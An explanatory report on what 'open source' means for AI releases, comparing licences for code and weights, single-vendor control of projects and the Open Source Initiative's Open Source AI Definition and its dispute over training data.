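# Open-source and public-source AI releases: what the terms mean and why the difference matters for governance

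## What is published and who controls it

An organisation that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system can keep it on its own servers or publish parts of it for anyone to download. Those parts may be program code or the model's weights, which are the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Developers and journalists call many such releases "open source". Programmers have used the phrase for software since 1998, and they mean two things by it that need not go together: what the public has the right to do with the published work, and a way of running a project in which outsiders help to write the next version and have some say over it.

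A company can let anyone use and change its code while keeping control of the official version, as OpenAI does with Codex CLI. Codex CLI is a coding agent, a program that passes a user's request to a language model and then edits files and runs commands as the model directs. OpenAI publishes its code under Apache-2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. But the rules for outside contributors, in the *Contributing* file of version 0.152.0, state, "We do not accept external code contributions or pull requests." A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for a project's maintainers to accept or refuse. OpenAI says that good changes depend on knowing the architecture and the roadmap, and that reviewing an outsider's code can take longer than writing the fix. It still asks outsiders for bug reports and analysis. *From Policy Documents to Closing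 the Gate*, by the developer Tadashi Shigeoka (2026), records that OpenAI limited pull requests to invited people in January 2026. The company has since ended the invitations too, but has kept the Apache-2.0 licence.

Block, a payments company, started the other agent, goose. In December 2025 it handed goose over to become a founding project of the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that hosts shared software projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The code moved there in April 2026 (Neale, 2026, *goose repo and site migrating to aaif*). The project page, Agentic AI Foundation's *goose*, lists 4,280 contributors and 914 contributing organisations. Outsiders can still write code for goose, but less freely than before. With 184 pull requests waiting, Osinga (2026), in *Moving to issues as the new PRs*, announced that maintainers would close any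 that did not carry out a change already agreed in public discussion. Osinga wanted to keep outsiders involved in design, and warned of a future of "public code but no meaningful public participation". Codex CLI is already close to that, although OpenAI contributed another of the foundation's founding projects.

Anyone who downloads goose or Codex may do much the same things with it, but only goose gives outsiders a way to get a bug fix into the official version. Someone who fixes a bug in Codex can report it and hope the developers act on it, or start a fork, a separate version begun from a copy and run by someone other than the original developers.

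### The parts of a release

OpenAI also publishes only part of Codex. Its *Open Source* page lists the command-line program and its developer kit as open, and the editor extension and web version as closed. The models that Codex normally calls stay on OpenAI's servers. Readers therefore need to know what a release contains before asking what rights it gives. This is more complicated for an AI model than for ordinary software, where the source code is nearly everything.

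The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software and approves licences under it. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into training data, weights, and the code that prepares the data and trains the model. Documentation and inference code, which runs the finished model, also matter to anyone trying to use a release.

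Inference code loads a model's weights and computes an output from an input. Outsiders who have the code can see the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers), but they cannot run the model without the weights. The code is often the least revealing part of a release, because many models share similar designs and volunteers can write a new version from a good description.

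Anyone with a model's weights and inference code can run it on their own machines, keep their data there, and go on using that exact model after its developer stops supporting it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its weights and therefore its behaviour. A model released this way is called open-weight, whether or not the developer releases anything else. Users pay for hardware and electricity, or pay a hosting company of their choice. The weights do not contain a readable record of how they were produced. Researchers can probe them to learn something about why the model gave a certain answer, but cannot look up which training documents led to it.

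Training code shows how the developer filtered and mixed the data, the order in which the data was used, and the training settings. With enough computing power, an outsider can apply the same method to other data and train a different model. But Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that limited access to computing means few can participate, even where code and models are open.

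With the training data, outsiders can search for private records, copyrighted books, or the questions of a test on which the model later scored well. They can also run experiments that would be impossible with only the final weights. The OSI's example is Olmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Olmo's developers published the full dataset and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at stages during training. Researchers inserted new facts into the training data, resumed training from the checkpoints, and observed when the model memorised each fact and when it lost it.

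Documentation includes the papers and summary sheets in which a developer describes the model, its intended uses and its test results. It saves outsiders a lot of guesswork, but they can check it only if the other parts of the release are available. A description of the training data can partly replace the data itself, and how far it can do so is the main dispute over the Open Source AI Definition, which the OSI adopted in October 2024.

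Published models differ widely in how many of these parts they include. Meta released Llama 2 with its weights and architecture. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and described its training methods, but did not release the training data. For this reason, Smith and colleagues treat openness in AI as a spectrum, and they report that the field has no agreed definition of it.

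Openness is usually judged by four freedoms from the free-software movement. A person should be free to use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without modifications, without asking the owner's permission. Richard Stallman, the movement's founder, first wrote a definition of free software in 1986, and the OSI turned much the same idea into ten criteria for licences in 1998. For an ordinary program, all four freedoms require the source code and a licence that permits these acts. For a model, the parts required depend on the freedom. Using and sharing it require the weights and the inference code, and studying it properly also requires the data and the training code.

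The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that open weights allow only some of the open-source freedoms, and only to a degree, and it counts modification among the limited ones. It has a strong case that open weights limit study, and Olmo is good evidence for this, but its case on modification is weaker. Fine-tuning can substantially change a model's behaviour without any of the original data, though it cannot remake the model from a different starting point. The OSI also has a stake in the argument, since it is recommending releases that meet its own definition.

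### "Public source" and its relatives

A developer could publish every part of a model, including its data, and still decide alone what goes into the next version. Outsiders may have even less influence over weights than over code, because they can't submit a correction to one number among billions as they would to a line in a program. Several writers on software have tried to name this situation, in which the work is public but the developer alone controls the project.

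David Burns, a software engineer, proposed the term "public source" in 2016 after a conversation on Twitter about whether a newly published program would get any support. *Public Source vs Open Source* (Burns, 2016) observes that people had come to expect a community around open source, but much published code has none. Burns defined public source as "everything that open source has minus all community side of things". The example was Android, Google's operating system for phones. Anyone can see the code and build on it, but Google "seemingly" did not care about receiving patches, meaning proposed changes. Burns did not intend this as an accusation, and wrote that most projects on the code-hosting site GitHub probably belong in the same category and that open source has to grow out of public source. The post was partly a plea to leave alone the volunteers who had given their code away and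 owed nobody any support.

"Public source" has no standards body to define it, as the OSI does for "open source", and Burns's definition covers both a hobbyist's abandoned weekend project and Android. From here on, this report uses the term more narrowly, for code or weights that anyone can read, and often reuse, but that one company controls, deciding all changes itself and accepting few or no outside contributions. Public source is also different from "public AI", which usually means AI that governments or other public bodies pay for. A publicly funded model may be open or closed, and a public-source release normally comes from a private firm.

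SQLite, a small database engine, is "open-source" but "not open-contribution", its developers write on their website. They restrict contributions mainly to keep the code in the public domain, where nobody owns it. A single fragment under someone else's copyright would compromise that status, so contributors have to sign an affidavit giving up their rights. The developers used to state on the site that they did not accept patches at all, and many people took this literally. D. Richard Hipp, who founded SQLite, objected in December 2025 that the team does not "refuse" outside work but is very selective. Willison (2025), in *Copyright Release for Contributions To SQLite*, apologised for having spread the error and counted 38 accounts that had ever committed code, probably including some duplicates. The developers now write that they take no patches from "random people on the internet".

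Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who drafts software licences, coined "outer source" in 2019 for open software made by closed methods. The term reverses "inner source", which companies already used for running a closed, in-house project by open-source methods. In *Outer Source*, Mitchell defended the practice on the grounds that good software has often come from small, closed teams. Mitchell also noted that none of the bodies that define free or open-source software asks a project to welcome outside patches, publish its revision history or keep any public governance structure. An earlier example was Microsoft's ASP.NET MVC, a toolkit for building websites, which had an open licence although its team took no outside code. Haack (2012), in *Open Source and Open Source Software Are Not The Same Things*, still considered it open-source software, because it is people, not source code, who accept contributions.

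Riehle (2009), in *The Commercial Open Source Business Model*, sorted open-source projects by who controls and owns them, and credited Capra and Wasserman with the same division. A community of stakeholders controls community open source, such as the Linux operating system, the Apache web server and the PostgreSQL database. A single stakeholder controls commercial open source, such as the MySQL database or the sales software SugarCRM, in order to make money from it. "Commercial" was a poor label, since many firms earn money from Linux without controlling it. In November 2010, in *The Single-Vendor Commercial Open Source Business Model*, Riehle changed it to "single-vendor", which is now the common name for an openly licensed project under one company's control.

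According to Riehle, the company keeps control by owning the full copyright, along with the patents and trademarks. An outside patch would introduce a second owner, so the company either rejects patches or requires contributors to sign over their rights first. As sole owner, it can offer the same code free under an open licence and sell it under a commercial one to customers who want different terms.

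These terms overlap but don't match. Burns considers whether a project has a community, SQLite's developers whether it takes patches, Mitchell how its developers work, and Riehle who owns it. Clojure, a programming language that Mitchell discusses, takes outside contributions, but contributors sign an agreement that consolidates the rights with its creator, Rich Hickey, personally. By contrast, the web browser Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests in June 2026, as Kling (2026) announced in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, but it kept its open licence. A non-profit runs it, and no company owns it. Whether a project takes patches is easy to check from outside and is a useful but inconclusive sign of who controls it.

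### Two questions, four combinations

Rights in the published work are therefore separate from control of the project, and a release can combine the two in any of four ways. *The Future of the Open Source Definition* (Riehle, 2023) sets out such a grid for software, with licence on one side and governance on the other. The grid below applies the same layout to AI projects and the software around them.

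| | Several parties share control | One company controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Open licence** | PyTorch, goose | Android, Codex CLI |
| **Restricted licence** | BLOOM | Llama |

PyTorch is a code library that many researchers use to build and train neural networks. Meta created it, published it under a permissive open licence, and in 2022 passed it to a foundation with several large companies on its board. Influence over PyTorch may be less evenly spread than the word "foundation" suggests, even though the arrangement is secure on paper. Smith and colleagues use PyTorch as an example of how owners of shared infrastructure shape a whole field's default designs and working habits.

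Burns classified Android correctly, with two qualifications. Android's core code is under open licences, but the apps and services that Google adds to most phones are not part of that code. Google alone makes the decisions, but it does accept some patches from outsiders.

BLOOM is a language model that BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released in 2022. Its licence forbids certain uses, which alone makes it fail the OSI's test, because an open-source licence may not discriminate between purposes. BLOOM also has no real counterpart in Riehle's grid, where the box for restricted licences and open collaboration holds inner source, which stays inside one organisation. BigScience worked across many institutions and published the result with conditions because its members thought some uses were wrong. "Shared control" refers only to how they made the model, so it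 doesn't mean that anyone still maintains it.

Meta trains the Llama family of downloadable models, decides what each version contains, and writes its own licence limiting who may use them and for what. Smith and colleagues note that neither the OSI nor the European Union recognises Llama 2 as open source. The press has used the phrase "open source" most loosely for this release.

In the narrower sense, "public source" covers the whole right-hand column, including both Llama and Android. "Single-vendor" fits only the upper box in that column, because the term implies an open licence. "Source-available" concerns rights and means that the code can be read but its licence withholds some open-source rights, most often the right to compete with the owner.

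### Whether control predicts rights

Projects exist in all four combinations of what is published and who controls it, so at a given moment neither determines the other. Over several years the two may be less independent. Thierry Carrez, general manager of the OpenInfra Foundation and then vice-chair of the OSI, made this case in a 2024 talk, *Single-vendor is the new proprietary*, and in an essay, *Why single vendor is the new proprietary*. He calls single-vendor projects a "relicensing time bomb" and argues that the company behind one regards the software as its exclusive property and means to capture all the value in it. The company can change the licence of future versions whenever it likes, either because contributors have signed over their rights or because the existing licence is permissive enough. In his view, the open licence is therefore a tactic for winning users, and the company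 will drop it when it stops being profitable.

Riehle expects the same outcome and gives an economic reason. A company needs the goodwill that an open licence brings while its product is young. As the product matures, the company needs that goodwill less, has investors to satisfy, and may face a large cloud company selling the same code as a service. Riehle lists MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp among the firms that have moved from open licences to source-available ones.

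The mechanism is convincing and the cases are real, but the prediction is less secure because both writers name companies that switched licences and neither counts the single-vendor projects that did not. SQLite fits their argument poorly. One company, Hwaci, employs all its developers, yet the code is freer than any licence would make it, because Hwaci holds no copyright in it and so has no legal privilege over anyone else who downloads it. This suggests that the danger lies in one firm's ownership more than in a closed team. Even after a licence change, users keep their rights in the old version and can fork it if they have the people to maintain a fork.

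Carrez calls everything outside open collaboration proprietary. In *Please Help Keep our Language Precise*, Riehle says he thinks calling openly licensed code closed only confuses people, and he suggests "neo-proprietary" for the single-vendor kind. Riehle's usage is better because someone deciding whether they may legally build on Codex CLI needs to know that the license allows it, whatever they think of OpenAI's contribution rules.

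A third proposal, from the software company Sentry, is to keep "open source" for community projects and call commercial ones "Fair Source". Sentry sells a single-vendor product, so it has an interest in the outcome. openpath.quest's *The Historical Case for Fair Source* traces the ambiguity to 1998 and Mozilla, the first project called open source. Netscape, the browser company behind Mozilla, wrote a licence that let it use other people's changes in its proprietary products without giving them the same right over Netscape's code. But Fair Source requires a licence that forbids competition at first and becomes open later. It therefore changes the rights to the code, although the complaint is about control, and the label doesn't fit a project like Codex CLI, whose licence is already open.

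The other remedy would be to add governance to the definition of open source. The OSI's ten criteria apply to licences and do not cover how a project makes decisions. Its founders did have a method of development in mind, and the OSI's website has long credited open source with "distributed peer review and transparency of process", but this appears in a general description, not in the criteria. In *The Missed Opportunity in Defining Open Source #OpenCoreSummit*, Riehle regrets the omission. Enthusiasts have repeatedly asked the OSI to correct it, but Riehle wrote in 2023 that their calls "have led nowhere". Vendors oppose the change, and companies now pay for most open-source development. It would also be hard to write a test of open governance that a reviewer could apply to real projects, though Riehle thinks the Apache Software Foundation's written principles might be a start.

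There is also a case for leaving the definition alone. Mitchell thinks programmers could only have agreed on something as narrow as source code and licence terms, because they hold such strong and incompatible opinions about process. Hickey calls open source "a licensing and delivery mechanism, period". When the OSI was drafting its AI definition, a participant in the forum thread *Open-washing and unspoken assumptions of OSS* saw no need to state that governance was out of scope, since the software definitions had never stated it. The finished AI definition sets no rule about who runs a project. Riehle suggests keeping the definition as it is and having an independent foundation certify good conduct separately, with a mark that a vendor could earn and later lose.

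## What licences for code and weights permit

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a program, and only the copyright owner may copy, change or distribute it. A licence lets other people do some of these things, on conditions, while the owner keeps the copyright. An open-source licence gives that permission "to everyone at once, in advance", as Robertson (2026) writes in *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* Someone who ignores the conditions may be infringing the copyright, as a US appeals court held about an open-source licence in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robertson also notes that a licence does not settle who runs the project.

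### Four kinds of licence

Permissive licences require little more than credit. Under the MIT licence, anyone may "deal in the Software without restriction" if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright licence, and a similar one for any patents that contributors hold in the work. Someone who passes the work on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. They may charge for the work and keep their own source code secret.

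Copyleft licences let people do the same things, including selling the work, but require them to pass on the same freedoms. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which Stallman wrote for free software. Anyone who distributes a changed version of a GPL program must supply its source code and, under version 3, must "license the entire work, as a whole, under this License". These duties apply only to distribution, so a company can change a GPL program, run it on its own servers and sell access to it without publishing the source code.

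Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), such as BLOOM's, restrict what people may use a model for. Users may adapt and sell the model, but they must avoid a list of forbidden uses and impose the same list on anyone they pass the model to. BLOOM's list includes giving medical advice and interpreting medical results.

Some companies write their own licences. Meta does this for Llama, and Google did it for Gemma, its family of downloadable models, until April 2026. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still apply to every version before Gemma 4. Anyone who distributes one of those models must include Google's use restrictions in their own agreements "as an enforceable provision". Google may also restrict "(remotely or otherwise)" any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms, although it is hard to see how it could do so on someone else's computer. If Google terminates the agreement for a breach, the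 user must delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions. The terms also cover separate models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma.

Google dropped all of these terms for Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0. It said in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Two firms that use Gemma may therefore have quite different rights, depending on which version each uses.

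| | Any purpose? | May the user sell it? | Terms on a published fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permissive** (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Yes | Yes | The user's choice, with the original notices |
| **Copyleft** (GPL) | Yes | Yes, with source code | The same licence |
| **Use-restricted** (BLOOM's RAIL) | No, a list of uses is forbidden | Yes | The user's choice, with the forbidden uses included |
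| **Company** (Llama 4) | No, and the largest firms need Meta's consent | Yes, with "Built with Llama" on display | Meta's licence, and a name that starts with "Llama" |

Permissive licences are the most common for models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of January 2026. It found that 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions. It found no explicit licence for 15%, which leaves a cautious user without clear permission to do anything with those models.

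### A hospital supplier under Apache and under Llama

Suppose a firm selling software to hospitals wants to fine-tune a model to summarise patients' records, sell the result, and publish the new weights.

If the firm starts from Gemma 4, Apache 2.0 permits all of this. The firm can download the weights and train them further without stating a purpose or agreeing to a use policy. If hospitals use the model over the internet, the firm is not distributing copies, so Apache's conditions on distribution do not apply. If the firm installs the model on the hospitals' own machines or publishes the weights, it must include the licence and notices and mark the files it changed. It may license its own changes under different terms, but it may use Google's trademarks only as is customary to say where the model came from. Privacy law and medical device rules apply in every case, as they would with any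 model.

The firm has more to check before it starts using Llama 4, starting with a limit on user numbers. Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), a licensee whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had "greater than 700 million monthly active users in the preceding calendar month" must request a separate licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". The count is for the month before Llama 4's release in April 2025, so a firm that exceeds the limit later keeps its rights. Meta has used the same figure since Llama 2 in 2023, when Fortune (2023) called it a "little-noticed clause". The limit affects a handful of technology companies, and a hospital supplier will easily fall below it.

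The firm's location matters more. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the licence incorporates, withholds the rights to multimodal models (those that take in images as well as text) from companies with their principal place of business in the European Union. The Llama 4 models are multimodal, so a supplier based in Lyon has to find another model. A hospital in Lyon can still buy a product that an American supplier built on Llama 4, because the exclusion does not cover end users. No licence with a clause like this, or like the 700 million limit, could meet the Open Source Definition, which rules out discrimination against persons or groups.

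An American supplier may fine-tune the model within the use policy. In its policy for Llama 3, Meta prohibits the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", including medicine, and the processing of health information without legally required consents. Llama 4's policy has equivalent prohibitions. A tool that summarises records for doctors is probably allowed, but one that diagnoses patients without a doctor may not be. Most of what these clauses forbid is already illegal, but under Meta's terms an illegal use also breaches the licence. The policy also requires the supplier to tell end users about any known dangers of its system.

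To sell the product, even as a hosted service, the firm must supply a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama", for instance on its website. The firm must also indemnify Meta, which means covering the cost if a third party, such as a patient, brings a claim against Meta over the firm's use of the model. Apache 2.0 imposes this kind of duty only on firms that choose to offer a warranty or take on liability.

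The firm can publish its fine-tuned weights, but it must begin their name with "Llama" and include Meta's agreement and a copyright notice. It owns its changes but not the underlying Llama weights, so it can't release the whole under Apache 2.0. If it breaks any term, Meta may terminate the agreement, and the firm must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". It also loses its licence if it sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the firm's intellectual property. Since the product consists mostly of Llama's weights, losing the licence would in practice mean losing the product.

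An American supplier can therefore carry out its plan under either licence. For a small firm, the indemnity and the termination clause are a much bigger worry than the 700 million limit that journalists noticed.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

These licences all assume that the developer has rights in the weights, which is legally unsettled. Courts accept that copyright covers source code, but Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent for weights. They follow the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who argued in 2025 that weights are probably not protected. Copyright requires a human author, and a training algorithm computes the weights. A developer could cite the human choice of data, architecture and settings, but nobody chose the billions of resulting numbers that the developer publishes.

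If courts take this view, users of a permissively licensed model lose very little, because they could already do nearly anything with it. Developers who attached conditions would lose, because a copyleft duty or a ban on certain uses would bind people only as a contract, and so only if they agreed to it. Meta's agreement takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or simply uses the model. Clicking is good evidence of consent, but someone who copied the weights from another site may never have seen the terms. Chae and colleagues write that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

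Software licences also fit models badly for reasons unrelated to authorship. The GPL defines source code as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications". This is clear for a program, but for a model it could mean the weights, which people fine-tune, or the data and code needed to retrain it. It is also unclear whether a model trained on another model's outputs counts as a modified version of that other model. A licence on weights grants no rights in the training data, so a novelist whose book is in the data can still bring a claim against someone using a model under the MIT licence.

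One release can also come with terms that contradict each other. DeepSeek made several smaller models by training other developers' models, including Llama, to imitate R1. It put the results under the MIT licence, but the terms of the original models still apply, so someone who reads only the MIT licence will miss Meta's naming rule and use policy. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample that Chae and colleagues studied, under Apache 2.0. A usage policy on its website also restricts what people may do with them, but neither the licences nor the models' documentation mentions it. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant rules out such limits. They are surely right about Qwen, because Alibaba has given everyone irrevocable permission and can hardly withdraw part of it on a page that users had no reason to read.

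### Enforcing use restrictions

There is little sign that developers enforce these restrictions. Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly broke AI companies' terms, and that companies had suspended some accounts but had not gone to court for damages or an injunction. A company that has published its weights has no accounts to suspend and usually cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the best-known case, the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. They conclude that access to the weights matters more for governance than legal restrictions do. One allegation is weak support for such a general claim, but the claim is consistent with the legal and practical obstacles to enforcement.

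Developers can apply their policies technically by training a model to refuse requests that violate them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the risks Meta tried to reduce in training Llama 2 closely match the prohibitions in the model's use policy. Such training works fairly well for closed models, alongside account suspensions. But Özcan and colleagues note that when the weights are open, a user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, at little cost.

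The restrictions probably have most effect on people who were unlikely to do much harm. A company in Lyon with lawyers and customers will avoid Llama 4, but an anonymous criminal has no reason to obey the licence. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult but still propose adapting Apache 2.0 for models and attaching a use policy. They also want users to acknowledge the safety information before download, and hosting sites to remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Removal is the most practical of these measures because it needs no court, although copies elsewhere would survive. A licence with such a use policy would not be open source under the OSI's rules. Nobody knows how much misuse these policies prevent, and Chae and colleagues list that as a question for future research.

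### OpenMDW, a licence written for models

The Linux Foundation has tried to write a licence that suits AI models without restricting their use. Its OpenMDW licence, first released in 2025, covers a model's architecture and weights, and any data, documentation and software that the developer supplies under it. Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the OSI on the foundation's behalf in August 2026, and wrote that researchers had complained that they could not work out which licence to put on which part of a release (*For Approval*, 2026).

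OpenMDW lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", under whatever copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights exist in them. This works whether or not the developer has a copyright in the weights, because users need no permission if no copyright exists. People who redistribute the model have to keep the licence and the notices but, unlike under Apache, need not mark their changes. The licence expressly puts no restrictions on the model's outputs. It cannot grant rights that belong to other people, so the novelist's claim remains.

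Nvidia had put 19 models under version 1.1 of OpenMDW when Dolan wrote. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own blog, counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers by the end of August, which is still few compared with the number under Apache 2.0.

Lawyers on the OSI's review list raised two serious objections. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes their patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Under Apache 2.0 and similar licences, only a patent suit ends any rights, and it ends only the patent permission. In a reply in *For Approval*, Fontana (2026), of the software company Red Hat, gave the example of a programmer who finds that a model has reproduced their code. If they sued, they would lose the right to use the model and any software that came with it. Dolan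 answered that the OSI had approved a comparable clause before.

Pamela Chestek, a lawyer, raised the other objection. The licence makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the model, and Chestek (2026) warned in *For Approval* that a court could read this as a duty. Users would be unable to meet that duty, particularly if the developer had not disclosed the training data, and the developer could then end their licence for failing to meet it. The Linux Foundation replied in the same thread that the clause only allocates risk, and offered to say so in its published guidance.

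Chestek's problem looks like a drafting error that one sentence could fix. Fontana's is harder to fix, because the foundation deliberately added copyright suits to version 1.1 after hearing from corporate lawyers. The clause favours companies that train models over the people whose work they trained on, which is odd for a licence meant to be neutral. Chestek also observed that the developer chooses which parts to put under OpenMDW. A developer may release only the weights, so nobody can judge how complete a release is from the licence's name.

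### Changing the licence later

A company that holds the rights in its code can release later versions under different terms, as Carrez warns, but it cannot withdraw an irrevocable permission it has already granted. The Linux Foundation made the same point about OpenMDW when it told the OSI that "released models keep the license text they shipped with".

HashiCorp, for example, changed the licence for future versions of its program Terraform in August 2023. Terraform sets up servers and networks from written descriptions. The company moved it from the Mozilla Public License, a mild form of copyleft, to the Business Source License, which let people read, change and use the code but not offer a product that competed with HashiCorp's. Earlier versions stayed under the Mozilla licence, and outside developers used that code to start a fork, OpenTofu, which the Linux Foundation now hosts.

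Model owners have recently moved the other way. Google loosened its terms with Gemma 4. In May 2026, the model developer Arcee AI switched its whole Trinity family, including models it had already published, to OpenMDW (Atkins, 2026, *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*). Gemma fits poorly with Carrez's prediction that single vendors drop open licences, because one company controls it and its licence has become more open. But Google could still tighten the terms for the next version.

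Fair Source, the label Sentry promotes, is meant to prevent surprises of this sort by fixing in advance, in the licence, when each version becomes open source. Sentry's licence sets the delay at two years, and the Business Source License sets it at four by default. The general practice is called delayed open-source publication. The idea is as old as the term "open source", and openpath.quest traces it to 1998, when Stallman suggested a limit of three or five years on Netscape's special rights in Mozilla's code.

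Carrez objects that the only open version would be two years old and full of known security holes. Sentry replies that users are expected to run the current version, and that the old one is insurance, because somebody can fork it if the company fails or raises its prices. Eric Raymond, a co-founder of the OSI, said that the guarantee "puts a bound on the business and legal risk". This is a fair answer for a mature program that changes slowly, but it is less convincing for AI models. A language model released two years ago is usually far behind current ones, so few people would want to build on it by the time it became open.

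## The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over training data

A licence sets out what people may do with the files they receive, but not which files a developer must publish. For ordinary programs, the second criterion of the Open Source Definition requires developers to publish source code in the "preferred form", meaning the version a programmer would choose to modify. A company that publishes only the compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read, fails this test whatever its licence permits. When the Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on AI in 2022, it had to ask what the preferred form for modifying a model was. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer.

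If the weights alone were the preferred form for modifying a model, any company could publish them under a suitable licence and call the model open source, however little it disclosed about how it made them. The alternative is to treat training data like source code, because developers build a model from data much as a compiler builds a program from source code. The data would then have to be public too, and few well-known models would qualify.

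The OSI chose a middle position for the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Developers must publish the weights, the code and a detailed description of the training data, but not always the data itself. The OSI rejects the comparison between training data and source code. People write the Linux kernel's source code, and others can read it and reliably build the same program from it. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, and even its creators struggle to repeat a training run. These differences are real, but someone who wants to change a model deeply may still need the data, and most of the dispute is about that.

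### What version 1.0 requires

The definition applies the four freedoms to AI systems. To exercise them, people must have the preferred form for modifying a system. For systems that learn from data, the Open Source Initiative divides this form into three parts.

"Data information" is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it can't share, and explain where the data came from, what it covers, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, including for a fee, and explain how to obtain it.

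The Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release all the code, including the code that filtered the data, trained the model and runs it, under an OSI-approved licence. The software definition has no equivalent rule, and programmers may build open-source code with a proprietary compiler. The OSI says the definitions differ because compilers are standardised and training code is not, so nobody could properly fork a model without the original training code.

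The parameters are the weights and any other configuration settings. The OSI asks for a licence on code but approved "terms" for parameters, because the law has not settled whether anyone owns weights. It mentions that developers might include checkpoints from intermediate stages of training, but does not require them.

These requirements apply to whatever part of a system a developer calls open source. A company can't publish weights alone and call them open source, because the definition requires "open source weights" to come with the code and data information behind them. This closes a loophole, but it is very different from how most people in the industry use the term. The definition contains no safety requirements, which the OSI considers a separate issue.

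The OSI classifies training data by what the law allows a developer to do with it, but these classes appear in its FAQ, not in the text of the definition.

| Class of data | What it covers | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Data that anyone may copy, keep, change and reshare | The data itself |
| **Public** | Data that others can inspect for as long as it stays available | Full details of where to get it, and a description in case it disappears |
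| **Obtainable** | Data that others can get, possibly by paying | Full details of where to get it |
| **Unshareable** | Data that the developer has an explainable reason not to share, such as personal information | A detailed description of what it is, how the developer collected it and what characteristics it has |

When training data cannot be shared, the OSI wants a description good enough for a hospital to create a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The hospital might then train a similar model, but it could not use the description to find errors in the original records or to check whether a particular patient was among them.

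In its answers, the OSI is stricter about open data than the definition is. It writes that such data "must be shared" and counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form. The definition requires a description and lists, but does not oblige a developer to publish a dataset. A slide presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that helps organisations manage their use of open source, calls for "the actual dataset, when allowed". In September 2026 the OSI described the requirement as either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. These rules differ, so a developer with a freely shareable dataset who published only a thorough list would meet the text of version 1.0 but not the rule in the OSI's answers.

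"Substantially equivalent" is vague as well. The OSI describes a skilled person as someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the task, but it gives no measure of equivalence in either document. The phrase could mean similar test scores or similar behaviour in general, and a developer has to guess which. It can't mean an identical model, since the OSI says that training is hard to repeat.

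### How the OSI wrote it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) first had in mind a slower process, modelled on the drafting of version 3 of the GPL, that would end in 2025. According to its own account, partners unanimously thought this was too long. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning and that European regulators would write a definition without them. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required support from people who build, deploy and use AI and from people affected by it, as well as examples of existing systems that met the definition, which ruled out before any vote a definition that no current system could meet.

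The OSI hired the firm Do Big Good to run the process as "co-design", in which people affected by a decision help make it. More than 50 volunteers took part. Participants in workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms to AI in late 2023, but the discussion then stalled over training data.

To move the definition forward, the OSI set up working groups in early 2024 on four systems whose developers called them open: BLOOM, Llama 2, the language model Pythia from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, and the image-analysis code library OpenCV. The groups had 32 members, and each included people connected with the system it studied, such as two Meta employees in the Llama 2 group. Members took a list of components from a draft of the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme for grading releases, and voted on whether people needed each one to use, study,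 modify and share the system. They entered their votes under their initials in a public spreadsheet.

The OSI posted the totals on 1 March 2024. It classed the training code, inference code, architecture, parameters and supporting libraries as "required", and the code for preparing data as "likely required". It classed training datasets as "maybe required", along with testing datasets, usage documentation and the research paper. The next draft required only the components rated above "maybe required". The OSI has since explained that it chose this cutoff arbitrarily, to test whether a definition that did not require datasets would include systems that were clearly not open source, such as Llama.

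The final text's data requirements do not closely follow the vote. Most documentation of the data was rated "likely not required" in the vote, yet a detailed description of the data is one of the definition's three requirements.

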